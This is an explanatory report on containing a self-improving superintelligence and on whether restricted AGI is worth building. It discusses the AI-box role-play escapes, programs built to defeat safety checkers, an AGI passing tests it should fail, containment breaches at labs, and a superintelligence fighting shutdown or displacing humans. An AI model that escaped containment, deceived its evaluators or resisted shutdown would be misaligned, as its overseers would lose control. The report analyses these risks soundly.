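# Containment of self-improving AI, and whether AGI is worth building if superintelligence must be prevented

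## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. A superintelligence would far exceed the best people at nearly all of that work. The question is whether there is any reason to build AGI if people cannot live safely alongside a superintelligence. AGI that can do AI research might improve AI until it produces a superintelligence. If people forbid it from doing that work, it might not be useful enough to justify its dangers.

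The question matters in practice because companies are already trying to build self-improving AI. Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of its dangers while working to create it.

### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers do not agree on what AGI is. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure it with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Their score covers ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and reading. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both models are now old, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, use a lower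 standard, the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects definitions based on human ability, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so is a poor standard of generality.

Most of this dispute does not affect the argument, which depends on the ability to do AI research. The median person and most well-educated adults cannot design a language model, so a system could in principle match either group without raising any question about self-improvement. This report therefore sets the bar at the level of a skilled person across nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. An example would be a single system that could draft a merger contract, work through a difficult medical case and plan a month of machine-learning experiments, each about as well as a competent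 professional.

Genewein and colleagues measure superintelligence against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, and would do it perhaps ten times faster. A system that could match a whole research field's decade of work within a year would qualify. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain. Physical law and the difficulty of some computations would still limit a superintelligence.

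The argument can use a somewhat lower threshold, the abilities of the best individuals rather than those of the best large organisations. But the sources define their terms differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. An AI at expert level across the board, and no higher, is AGI as the term is used here. Genewein and colleagues place it between their two terms and think it would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence.

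### Recursive self-improvement

The idea that AGI would lead to superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his 1965 definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

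Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI designs and builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, with little or no human direction. The word "self" is a little misleading because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the process need not involve one program rewriting its own code. It can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. The defining feature is that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Neither a rising share of AI labour in a laboratory nor an improvement to one component is enough by itself to qualify.

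In recursive self-improvement, model A designs, trains and tests model B, and B, being a better researcher, produces model C sooner than A could have or makes C better. The term doesn't cover a coding assistant that saves an engineer an afternoon, even if the engineer works on AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the term strictly, as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states that "we are not there yet", although Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026.

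"Successor" covers both an altered version of the old system and an entirely new one, such as a better model that an AI trains from scratch without changing its own code. It also covers a more capable system that people build afterwards.

### Containment, alignment and separation

Containment means that people impose barriers to limit what an AI can reach and affect. For example, in October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said it would no longer let its frontier models (the most advanced ones) reach the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

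Alignment means making an AI's aims match what its makers, or humanity, intend. An aligned coding agent told to get a failing test to pass repairs the program, while a misaligned one might delete the test. Containment is a different protection that relies on a barrier, whatever the AI's aims. A perfectly aligned system would be safe without a barrier, but developers use containment and alignment together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists containment in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) under the research stage and alignment testing under the later stage of use inside the company.

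Separation is a lasting state in which people and a superintelligence exist side by side with little contact and no conflict. For example, a superintelligence might run on platforms in orbit and take its materials from asteroids, while people on Earth go on farming, trading and looking after one another. Separation lasts because the superintelligence doesn't want to end it, or has some reason not to, whereas containment depends on a barrier that humans maintain.

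### Where the argument comes from

The argument discussed here starts from the idea of separation, which a writer using the name mkualquiera proposed in early 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated the risks of AI. mkualquiera observed that most discussions of superintelligence end in either extinction or utopia, and suggested a third outcome. A superintelligence would come to want different things than people do, and would trade in them too quickly and in ways too complex for people to follow, so its economy would gradually separate from the human one. In the end, it might seem to people as if superintelligence had never happened. mkualquiera thought the great danger was in trying to prevent this separation, because no containment would hold a superintelligence determined to get out, and a breakout would be more violent than a gradual separation.

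A reader in the comments was not convinced and asked why a superintelligence would leave alone the resources that people need. It might just as well blot out the sun for a year or ten to gain computing power, and only later learn to do without such measures. The reader then granted the thesis for the sake of argument and considered what would follow. At best, people would not benefit from building a superintelligence, and it would go on leaving them alone only if they never built another. To be sure of that, they would have to do without AGI capable of improving itself into one. The reader concluded that people should not build AGI at all, since they would soon lose it and it would not have helped them much, and asked whether the author agreed.

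The author did, "on both counts". One was the passage to separation, which mkualquiera called extremely dangerous even if the end state is peaceful. The other was the pointlessness of building a superintelligence on purpose, since no practical use would outweigh the risks. The author then listed three cases:

- Best case: people keep useful AGI tools below the threshold of self-improvement.
- Middle case: a superintelligence emerges, but separates without destroying humanity.
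- Worst case: humanity dies out during the transition.

The author thought it would be best to avoid superintelligence entirely, but that somebody was almost certain to create one by accident eventually. The author therefore advised putting most effort into surviving the transition and finding ways to negotiate with a superintelligence afterwards.

The reader and the author agreed about superintelligence, but their agreement did not extend to AGI. The reader concluded that people should build no AGI. In the author's best case, people keep a limited kind of AGI and find it useful, though the author never directly addressed whether AGI should be built.

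A second gap concerned exactly what people would have to give up. When another commenter asked whether the first superintelligence would need to interfere with humanity to stop others from arising, mkualquiera thought that in most scenarios it would not, unless people tried to build a new superintelligence that would stay inside the human economy and serve it. Success would give the first superintelligence a competitor for resources, and failure would produce a hostile newcomer whose values had been shaped by resistance to control. To rule this out, mkualquiera thought, both sides would have to commit themselves in advance. This prohibition is narrower than the first reader's, which covered any further superintelligence. The no-rival condition is the broader version, in which people build no further superintelligence in return for being left alone by the first.

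The author, mkualquiera, also softened the claim that people would gain nothing. When asked whether separation meant that no disease would ever be cured, mkualquiera answered that a superintelligence could solve such problems with trivial effort and hand over the answer once, like a blueprint.

### The premises

Restricted AGI is AGI that is prevented, by its design or by law, from improving itself or building a successor.

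- P1. Barriers cannot keep a superintelligence at a safe distance, and it would leave people alone, if at all, only while they build no rival.
- P2. So people may build no superintelligence, or no further one.
- P3. AGI able to improve itself would sooner or later produce a superintelligence.
- P4. So the only AGI that people may build is restricted AGI.
- P5. Restricted AGI, or AGI that people would soon lose, is not worth its risk.
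- Conclusion. People should not build AGI.

P1, P3 and P5 are premises, and P2 and P4 are intermediate conclusions. P1 and P3 are predictions about what advanced AI would do. P5 is a value judgement that depends on how much someone values the possible benefits of restricted AGI and how much risk they will accept for them.

Two of the steps also rely on unstated assumptions. The step from P1 to P2 assumes that people would need the distance because they cannot count on alignment. A superintelligence that reliably wanted what people want could live among them with no barrier or separation. The step from P2 and P3 to P4 assumes that nobody could let AGI improve itself for a while and then reliably stop it short of superintelligence. If somebody could, AGI that improves itself up to a limit would be permissible.

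### Before the first superintelligence, or after it

"Superintelligence must be prevented" can be advice for a world without superintelligence or for one that already has it. The "or" in P2 covers both cases, but they rest on different premises.

In a world without a superintelligence, such as the present one, the aim is that none ever comes into being. The failure of barriers matters a great deal, and so does the assumption about alignment. The no-rival condition is irrelevant, because there is nobody yet to impose it. It is enough that people could not rely on a superintelligence to leave them alone. P3 and P4 apply as they stand. The only part of P5 that matters is the part about restricted AGI, which asks whether AGI that is not allowed to improve itself would be worth the danger of having it.

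Now suppose that a superintelligence exists and has withdrawn. The aim is to avoid provoking it, so this version of the argument depends on the no-rival condition and fails if the first superintelligence does not care whether people build a second. The claim about barriers still matters, since people who could contain the first superintelligence would have less reason to fear its objections. P3 is still needed, though in practice the test would be whether the superintelligence believed that a given AGI could grow into a rival. P4 then describes the most that it might tolerate. The other half of P5 also belongs here, because the LessWrong reader's remark about AGI being taken away makes most sense if the superintelligence is what takes it away. The conclusion changes too, because people in such a world have probably built AGI already, and the advice becomes to give it up and not to build it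 again.

The reader's comment joins the two cases. It begins with what people would have to give up to be left alone afterwards and ends with advice for people now, who can foresee that loss and decide not to start. Someone who doubts the no-rival condition can still defend the conclusion, but only by arguing from the dangers of the first superintelligence.

In each case, P5 does not follow from P1 to P4. A person can accept P1 to P4 and still think restricted AGI would be well worth having, for medicine or engineering for example, so long as it never works on its own successor. That person would support building restricted AGI and nothing beyond it. The author's best case comes close to this position, though "AGI tools" could equally mean tool AI, which works under human direction and is either narrow or general but not autonomous. The difference matters for P5 because the worth of restricted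 AGI depends partly on how much of the same benefit people could get from tool AI at less risk.

The conclusion also follows without P5 if nobody can make a restriction on AGI hold. In that case, P4 permits only restricted AGI, which nobody can build, so the case against AGI is complete however useful restricted AGI would have been.

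## Can a superintelligence be contained?

According to the first half of P1, no barrier would keep a superintelligence at a safe distance. Taken literally, this is probably false. If people ran the machine in a sealed vault with no connection to anything, looked at none of its output and cut the power after a week, very likely nothing would happen. But nobody would pay to build a machine and then treat it that way, so the claim is worth testing only for a superintelligence that people also use.

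### The dilemma of isolation

A system that affects nothing outside its box is useless, but it affects the world whenever people act on its output. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates complete isolation with a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. A superintelligence inside one might do no harm, but people would give up its enormous potential benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book the paper draws on, argued that even limiting communication to a minimal channel could not fully guarantee safety.

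A superintelligence kept on computers with no outside connection could still have a very large effect on the world if people use its output. Suppose a company asks such a system for a drug against heart disease. Staff load in the medical data, and the system returns a molecular structure with instructions for synthesizing it. Chemists make the compound, doctors prescribe it, and some years later fifty million people are taking it, even though the system has remained isolated throughout.

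How safely people can use a drug designed by a superintelligence depends on how well they can check it. They can test it for toxicity and run clinical trials, as they do with drugs from human chemists, without inspecting the designer's motives. A trial measures results, so it works on a drug of any origin, but it covers some thousands of patients for a few years and looks for the harms that whoever planned it thought of. A superintelligence with aims of its own might be able to deliberately design a drug that passes every trial and does damage twenty years later, which a human chemist could do only by very bad luck. The same trial results are therefore weaker evidence of safety when a superintelligence designed the drug.

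The company could narrow the channel. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on this problem since at least 2012, suggested allowing a confined AI to give only yes-or-no answers. Chemists would have to propose compounds themselves and ask about each one. With k answers, the AI can pick out one option among at most 2^k, so twenty are enough to single out one compound among about a million. An AI that can steer chemists to the best of those compounds could also steer them to the worst, so narrowing the channel makes it both less useful and less dangerous.

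People don't need to trust a superintelligence's answer if they can check it themselves. For example, someone who asks for the factors of a large number can multiply them to confirm the answer. A drug can be only partly checked, and advice on how to run an economy can hardly be checked at all. Containment is therefore most useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Some valuable problems are of this kind, but many of the things people hope to get from a superintelligence are not.

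Containment can also burden developers. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, call a measure light if it is about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy if it severely reduces them or the system's usefulness. Restricting output to a few multiple-choice questions is heavy. They thought light measures would be enough for the research of 2016 but probably not for AGI that could improve itself, and they judged the measures proposed for superintelligence too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. A company in a race therefore has most reason to relax the barriers that are most likely to work.

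Containment also depends on the people guarding the AI. Babcock and colleagues recount an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial reason to refuse. Other people repeated the result. Such role-play cannot establish how often real staff would give in, but a superintelligence might be more persuasive than a human.

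### The computability argument

To use a confined system, someone has to judge which of its proposed actions are harmless. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, argues that no program can make this judgement correctly every time. The 2021 journal article repeats the proof with some changes to the surrounding text.

They define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts according to the output, R(D). The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. The Faraday cage does not count as containment in this sense because it blocks every action, even when there is no reason to predict harm.

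The containment algorithm has two parts. The first, a procedure called Harm(R, D), must always finish, returning "true" if running program R on input D would harm people and "false" if it would not. The second disables R or lets it run, depending on the result. The algorithm cannot work without Harm, and the proof that Harm cannot exist relies on the halting problem.

The halting problem is to predict, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. To see why, suppose a perfect predictor existed. Someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

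Alfonseca and colleagues turn a perfect harm detector into a perfect halting predictor:

1. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T stops when it runs on I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I with no connection to the outside world. If that run ever ends, HaltHarm goes on to do something that harms people.
3. The run of T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and only then.
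4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The result "true" means that T stops, and "false" means that it never does.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm does not exist.

The argument works even if nobody runs HaltHarm, because Harm has to give the right answer for every program that someone could write.

To extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program a computer can run, that the state of the world may contain any input to such programs, and that the machine can take at least one harmful action. Predicting whether the machine will do harm is then as hard as the problem for programs in general. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

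In the preprint's abstract, they call containment impossible in principle, but in the journal's abstract they call only "total containment" impossible. They also grant in the article that approximate methods might work, with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" at best. The Max Planck Society, which runs the institute where two of them worked, announced the result less carefully, under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

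The theorem in the journal article is about whether experts could reliably establish that a superintelligence was safe to release. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that people have already confined the superintelligence perfectly, so it doesn't address whether confinement would hold. It bears on P1 through the isolation dilemma, because people can't use a completely isolated superintelligence and so must judge what is safe to let out.

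### Limits of the theorem

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), objects that the theorem covers arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Specialists in formal verification have mathematically proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, behave as intended.

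Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They replied that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answered that a system can surpass people at every task they routinely face without being built to run arbitrary subroutines. This seems logically right, since a system can do a great many things without being able to run every possible program. It is less reassuring in practice because, as CSER accepts, a large program can be predictable in theory and still be far too complicated for anyone to predict.

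Instead of inspecting an arbitrary system, developers can build one with the guarantee already in it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a finite set of components with a proven property and combines them only in ways that preserve it. Ordinary neural networks already have one useful property of this kind, since each pass through the network takes a fixed amount of computation and therefore always halts. The paper therefore proposes adding a judge after the network, which is a function that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. This blocks every unapproved output without requiring any predictions about the network.

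The weakness, as they acknowledge, is the judge, because someone has to define which outputs are acceptable. Judging the heart drug would require knowing what the molecule does in fifty million people over several decades. Nobody knows how to write such a definition, although computability theory doesn't rule it out, and it would be harder to write for a superintelligence whose proposals people don't understand.

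Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a separate argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, who use Rice's theorem to infer that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes. Fox finds that this does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, moral or contained. The five-step proof above does not use Rice's theorem, so this objection does not affect it.

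#### Refusing whatever is undecided

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment requires the inspector to allow every harmless action. A cautious inspector would instead approve only the programs it could prove safe and refuse all others, including many harmless ones.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines what such a policy can achieve when an AI writes programs and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each may run. If a rule says "never do X", watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, but no method can certify every program that complies. The gatekeeper can still guarantee that it admits nothing forbidden if it works from a checkable list of safe programs. Operating systems already use this approach. For example, the widely used eBPF checker admits only add-on programs that it can prove safe.

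A sound checker's list always leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one for any sound checker. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds, the program never performs the act, and it is therefore safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, so the omissions are not limited to extremely long programs.

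A checking algorithm can therefore be perfectly safe in the narrow sense that it never approves a program that breaks a precisely stated rule, but no such algorithm can also approve every harmless program. This is a mathematical form of the isolation dilemma, though a much milder one, because people could still get a great deal of value from the programs a checker approves.

#### Typical programs and hostile ones

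A proof that every inspector must fail in some cases does not show how often those cases arise. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly observe that people use their phones even though billions of ordinary programs run with no formal guarantee that they will not start a nuclear war.

Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million short programs generated at random, and about 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Among the programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could settle, running each program for 32 steps and watching it missed at most 0.2% of the unsafe ones at any program length, and 128 steps missed none. Checking was much less reliable for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Each of these programs ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. Seven of the eight checkers tested failed at every time limit. The only one that was right ran the program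 for the full time allowed.

A checker's low failure rate on typical programs offers little reassurance about a superintelligence. A superintelligence trying to get something past the checker would choose which programs to submit, and might well work out how the checker operates. This is much closer to the hostile case than to a random sample of programs. The checker can still refuse programs, though, and if it is sound, it will never approve an unsafe one, however cleverly written.

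#### Finite machines

Turing's proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory and time. Real machines have neither, and for them the halting problem is solvable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, then after 2^m steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Anyone who watches for that long will know whether it ever does the forbidden thing.

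That takes too long to be practical. Three hundred bits can store only about 37 letters of text, but they have 2^300 possible states. That is roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A modern AI system uses many billions of times as much memory. Melo and colleagues add that checking one computer this way would require a much larger computer, which would itself need checking. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. Any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2^m steps on some program of about m bits.

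A time limit makes the question more manageable, because the checker only has to find out whether the program does anything forbidden within, say, an hour. But a checker that is always right will still need most of that hour for some programs, so it might as well run the program in a sandbox and block any forbidden operation. This is good enough for many purposes, because the sandbox can intercept harmful events inside the computer, such as deleting a file. It can't prevent the harm from the heart drug, which would happen years later and outside the computer.

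So the halting problem supports P1 less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a universal inspector that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one, but people could manage without one. The more serious obstacles are that harm has no precise definition, that it may appear long after the output has left the box, and that people would be checking the work of something much more capable than they are.

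### Containment as a testing measure

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy propose a more modest use for containment, testing a new system before its developers trust it. The tests may themselves be dangerous if the system is more capable than its developers expected, so a container should let them run the tests safely and get results they can believe. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is not enough, because test records are unreliable if the system can alter them. The researchers therefore also require protected logs, automatic shutdown if something looks wrong, repeatable runs and a reliable way to restore the hardware afterwards. They recommend layering different barriers so that one flaw does not defeat them all.

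In a follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote that containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They saw it as a tool for developing AGI that is safe for other reasons, because it has learned what people value or helps its makers correct its faults. An AGI with both properties would not need a container. They looked at the best software barriers of the time and found that every major product had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They saw no reason to think that any would hold against a smarter-than-human intelligence.

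Current practice is close to this model. OpenAI reserves its sandboxes for the research stage, so it removes the barrier as an AI system becomes useful to more people, which is roughly what one would expect from the isolation dilemma.

Even during research, isolation failed in several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) and later statements by OpenAI. After one of them, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in November that it had taken frontier training off the internet, that its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

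None of the models involved was a superintelligence. The failures are discouraging evidence about how well two leading companies build and operate barriers under commercial pressure, but they do not show that a better barrier is impossible. A company did stop its most valuable work for eleven days, which is somewhat encouraging. It could do so because it noticed the problem in time, and nobody should assume that a company would notice in time with a superintelligence.

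Stronger assurance would require an organised argument that a barrier is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft makers can load a wing until it breaks, but developers would have to finish a container for superintelligence before they had a superintelligence to test it on, using evidence from weaker systems.

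### How long control could last

P1 concerns a safe distance that lasts, and the pessimists have a stronger case here. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whom Babcock and colleagues quote, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought intelligence was inherently impossible to control. Yampolskiy (2022) draws on several fields in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* to argue that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". In the scenarios Bostrom examined, well-intentioned controls could easily backfire unless they also made the AI useless.

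Small risks add up over time. A barrier with a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of other years, would have about a one in two chance of surviving seventy years. The 1% is only illustrative, and engineers might reduce the real risk each year. If they reduced it quickly enough, the total risk could stay small however long the barrier had to last. But the confined system might also improve, and staff who have seen nothing go wrong for twenty years tend to become less careful.

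Yampolskiy's positions are in tension. In 2012, in a line that Alfonseca and colleagues quote, he wrote that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". If the box cannot hold a superintelligence forever either, the natural conclusion is not to build one. The testing view avoids this conclusion only if tests can reliably show that a system is aligned. If they do, people can open the box, and if they don't, people can shut the system down while the barrier still holds. But as Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016, an AGI that knows it is being tested will probably try to pass, even when it lacks the property being tested. A good result would then be weak evidence, and the developers would have to decide whether to switch off something very valuable because of a suspicion.

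P1 is therefore too strong, since nobody has proved that barriers must fail. The argument needs only the weaker claim that people have no barrier they could rely on to hold a superintelligence indefinitely while using it, and everything known so far supports that claim. Anyone who built a superintelligence without having solved alignment would be depending on it to stay contained by choice.

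## Would a superintelligence leave people alone?

If people cannot contain a superintelligence, how it treats them depends on its own aims. The second half of P1 is that it would leave people alone, if at all, only as long as they don't build a rival. It might interfere because it wants something that people need, or because people might build something that threatens it. These motives are independent, so a superintelligence with no use for anything on Earth could still have reason to interfere.

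### Why it might go elsewhere

In *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, the post that proposed separation, mkualquiera gives three main reasons to expect it. A superintelligence would want things that people don't value and couldn't understand, for which mkualquiera invents names such as "hyperwaffles". The ordinary matter and energy it needed would be far more plentiful in space, since Earth has only about 0.0003% of the solar system's mass. And fighting people for metals would take more resources than fetching them from an asteroid.

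A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum post, observes that many social scientists think war is usually more damaging and riskier than trade between well-informed parties who can negotiate. This supports the point about the harm of conflict, but it applies to parties able to hurt each other. The weaker people are, the less a superintelligence would lose by fighting them. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superintelligence, compares people's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which builders don't negotiate with.

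mkualquiera also lists three conditions under which separation would fail:

- The superintelligence runs short of resources early on, before it has developed alternatives.
- Only the human domain contains something it needs and cannot replace.
- Its goals specifically require it to consume things that people value.

mkualquiera thinks all three are unlikely, but early scarcity looks close to certain. Any superintelligence that people build will start on Earth, with Earth's power stations and factories. Another commenter objected that resources in space are harder to reach from here, and that people have historically satisfied their higher values by doing a great deal of farming and strip-mining. Even an incomprehensible project needs energy. mkualquiera replied that people need only make Earth slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time", which is a good deal less than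 a lasting separation.

The abundance of resources in space is not entirely reassuring either. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A superintelligence that went to the richest nearby source of matter and energy would therefore go to the Sun, which people need to survive.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send a stranger $77 without a reason.

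Yudkowsky argues only against the claim that the solar system is so large that even an uncaring superintelligence would leave Earth alone, and he seems clearly right. Even if a superintelligence would give up little by sparing Earth, it would still need a reason to do so. If it did care about people, it wouldn't need a large solar system to spare them, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

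A superintelligence with modest aims might take a few gigawatts and stop, but Yudkowsky thinks companies would not settle for such a system. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. This argument is persuasive about what companies will keep trying to build, but less so as a case that every AI able to solve hard problems must have unlimited aims, because a system might work tenaciously on a fixed task and then stop.

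Most of the answers to Yudkowsky in the comments try to give a superintelligence a reason to leave people alone. One commenter cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that it might care about people a little. Another estimates that Arnault has given around 0.1% of his wealth to charity. The same share of a superintelligence's income would pay for Earth's sunlight about two million times over, so a little care could be enough. Someone else thought the better comparison was a man who takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and makes it worth billions, after which the founder asks for a pension of $77 a year. People would be asking to keep what they already had, which seems easier to grant than a gift.

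Another suggestion was that a superintelligence might spare people to show any other superintelligences it met in space that it does not betray those who have helped it. But people could not retaliate, so sparing them would be weak evidence of how it would treat a party that could.

There is also a limit to what a superintelligence that cared a little about people would spend to keep them alive. Once machines had begun taking the planet apart, providing air and food would take many resources, and a superintelligence willing to spend only a dollar's worth on someone's survival would let that person die. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, suggested that if training could leave a trace of kindness in a superintelligence, it could also leave traces of darker human desires, such as to have power over others or see enemies suffer. Christiano had already excluded such cases because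 his claim was about an AI that was otherwise indifferent.

All of these answers except the one about reputation require a superintelligence to be at least partly aligned, and nobody knows how to guarantee even that.

### Surviving the transition

Even if a superintelligence would eventually move into space and leave people alone, it might kill them first without intending any harm. It could spend only a year on Earth preparing to leave, but a year without harvests would kill most of the human population. All its mines, factories and power lines would at first be on Earth, so the fastest way into space probably begins with using Earth heavily. MIRI describes a scenario in which self-replicating machinery spreads exponentially, and its waste products and heat make the planet uninhabitable within a few months.

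A superintelligence that expects to last for billions of years could go slowly, since it would lose almost nothing by waiting ten years. The sunlight argument makes the same point about energy, and both arguments have the same weakness. Even a small loss is a reason not to wait if the superintelligence gains nothing by waiting. It may also have a reason to hurry, because people are most dangerous to it early on, when they can still cut the power and have the laboratories to build a competitor.

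Each side's expectation of conflict can make conflict more likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the early period as a game in which human authorities either trust an AGI or try to shut it down, while the AGI either cooperates or fights. If fighting leaves the AGI at least as well off as peace would, conflict is the only equilibrium. People who expect a fight try to shut the AGI down, and an AGI that expects a shutdown has no reason to cooperate.

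mkualquiera's concession about the transition therefore matters more than it may seem to. If the transition is this dangerous, separation is an outcome only for whoever survives.

### Restraint from self-interest

A superintelligence that cares nothing for people might still treat them tolerably because it benefits from doing so. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the most careful case for this. He imagines a superintelligence that places no value on human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, it buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish, and finds three other forces that might restrain it.

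The mildest case is competition. Several superintelligences each control a territory, and people can move between them. If the local one takes everything, it gets a large amount S once, but people flee and it gets only a small amount s in each later period. If it merely skims, it gets a moderate amount T every period and people stay. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a unit of zinc next period compared with one now. It does better by skimming when

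δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the later income that a theft would destroy, and the right side is the immediate gain from the theft. For example, if S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

If there is only one superintelligence and people have nowhere to flee, the same inequality applies for a different reason. People who have lost everything have less incentive to produce, so a ruler who plans to stay does better by taxing them than by ruining them. Thompson takes this idea of an "encompassing interest" from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind that can restore itself from backups has no natural lifespan.

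In the bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. A superintelligence that wants more zinc then has to pay for it in advance, and it will do so if it values the delayed benefit of trade more than ignoring people. Thompson calls this trading on credit. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is impatient.

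Each restraint can fail in ways that seem quite likely. Competition ends if the superintelligences collude or one outgrows the others, and it helps people only if a neighbouring superintelligence would take less from them. Trading on credit fails if the superintelligence can make its own zinc, because people then have nothing to withhold.

The argument from encompassing interest is weaker than the inequality suggests, because Thompson lets the superintelligence trade, tax or steal, but not replace people. If replacement were possible in the example, the superintelligence could either tax people for 30 units of zinc every period, or use some resources at the start to remove them and then run the same mines with machines for 50 units per period. A very impatient superintelligence might not replace them, but a patient one would, since the extra 20 units per period would eventually make up for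 any fixed amount of resources used to remove them. The patience that protects people in Thompson's version would then give the superintelligence a reason to remove them.

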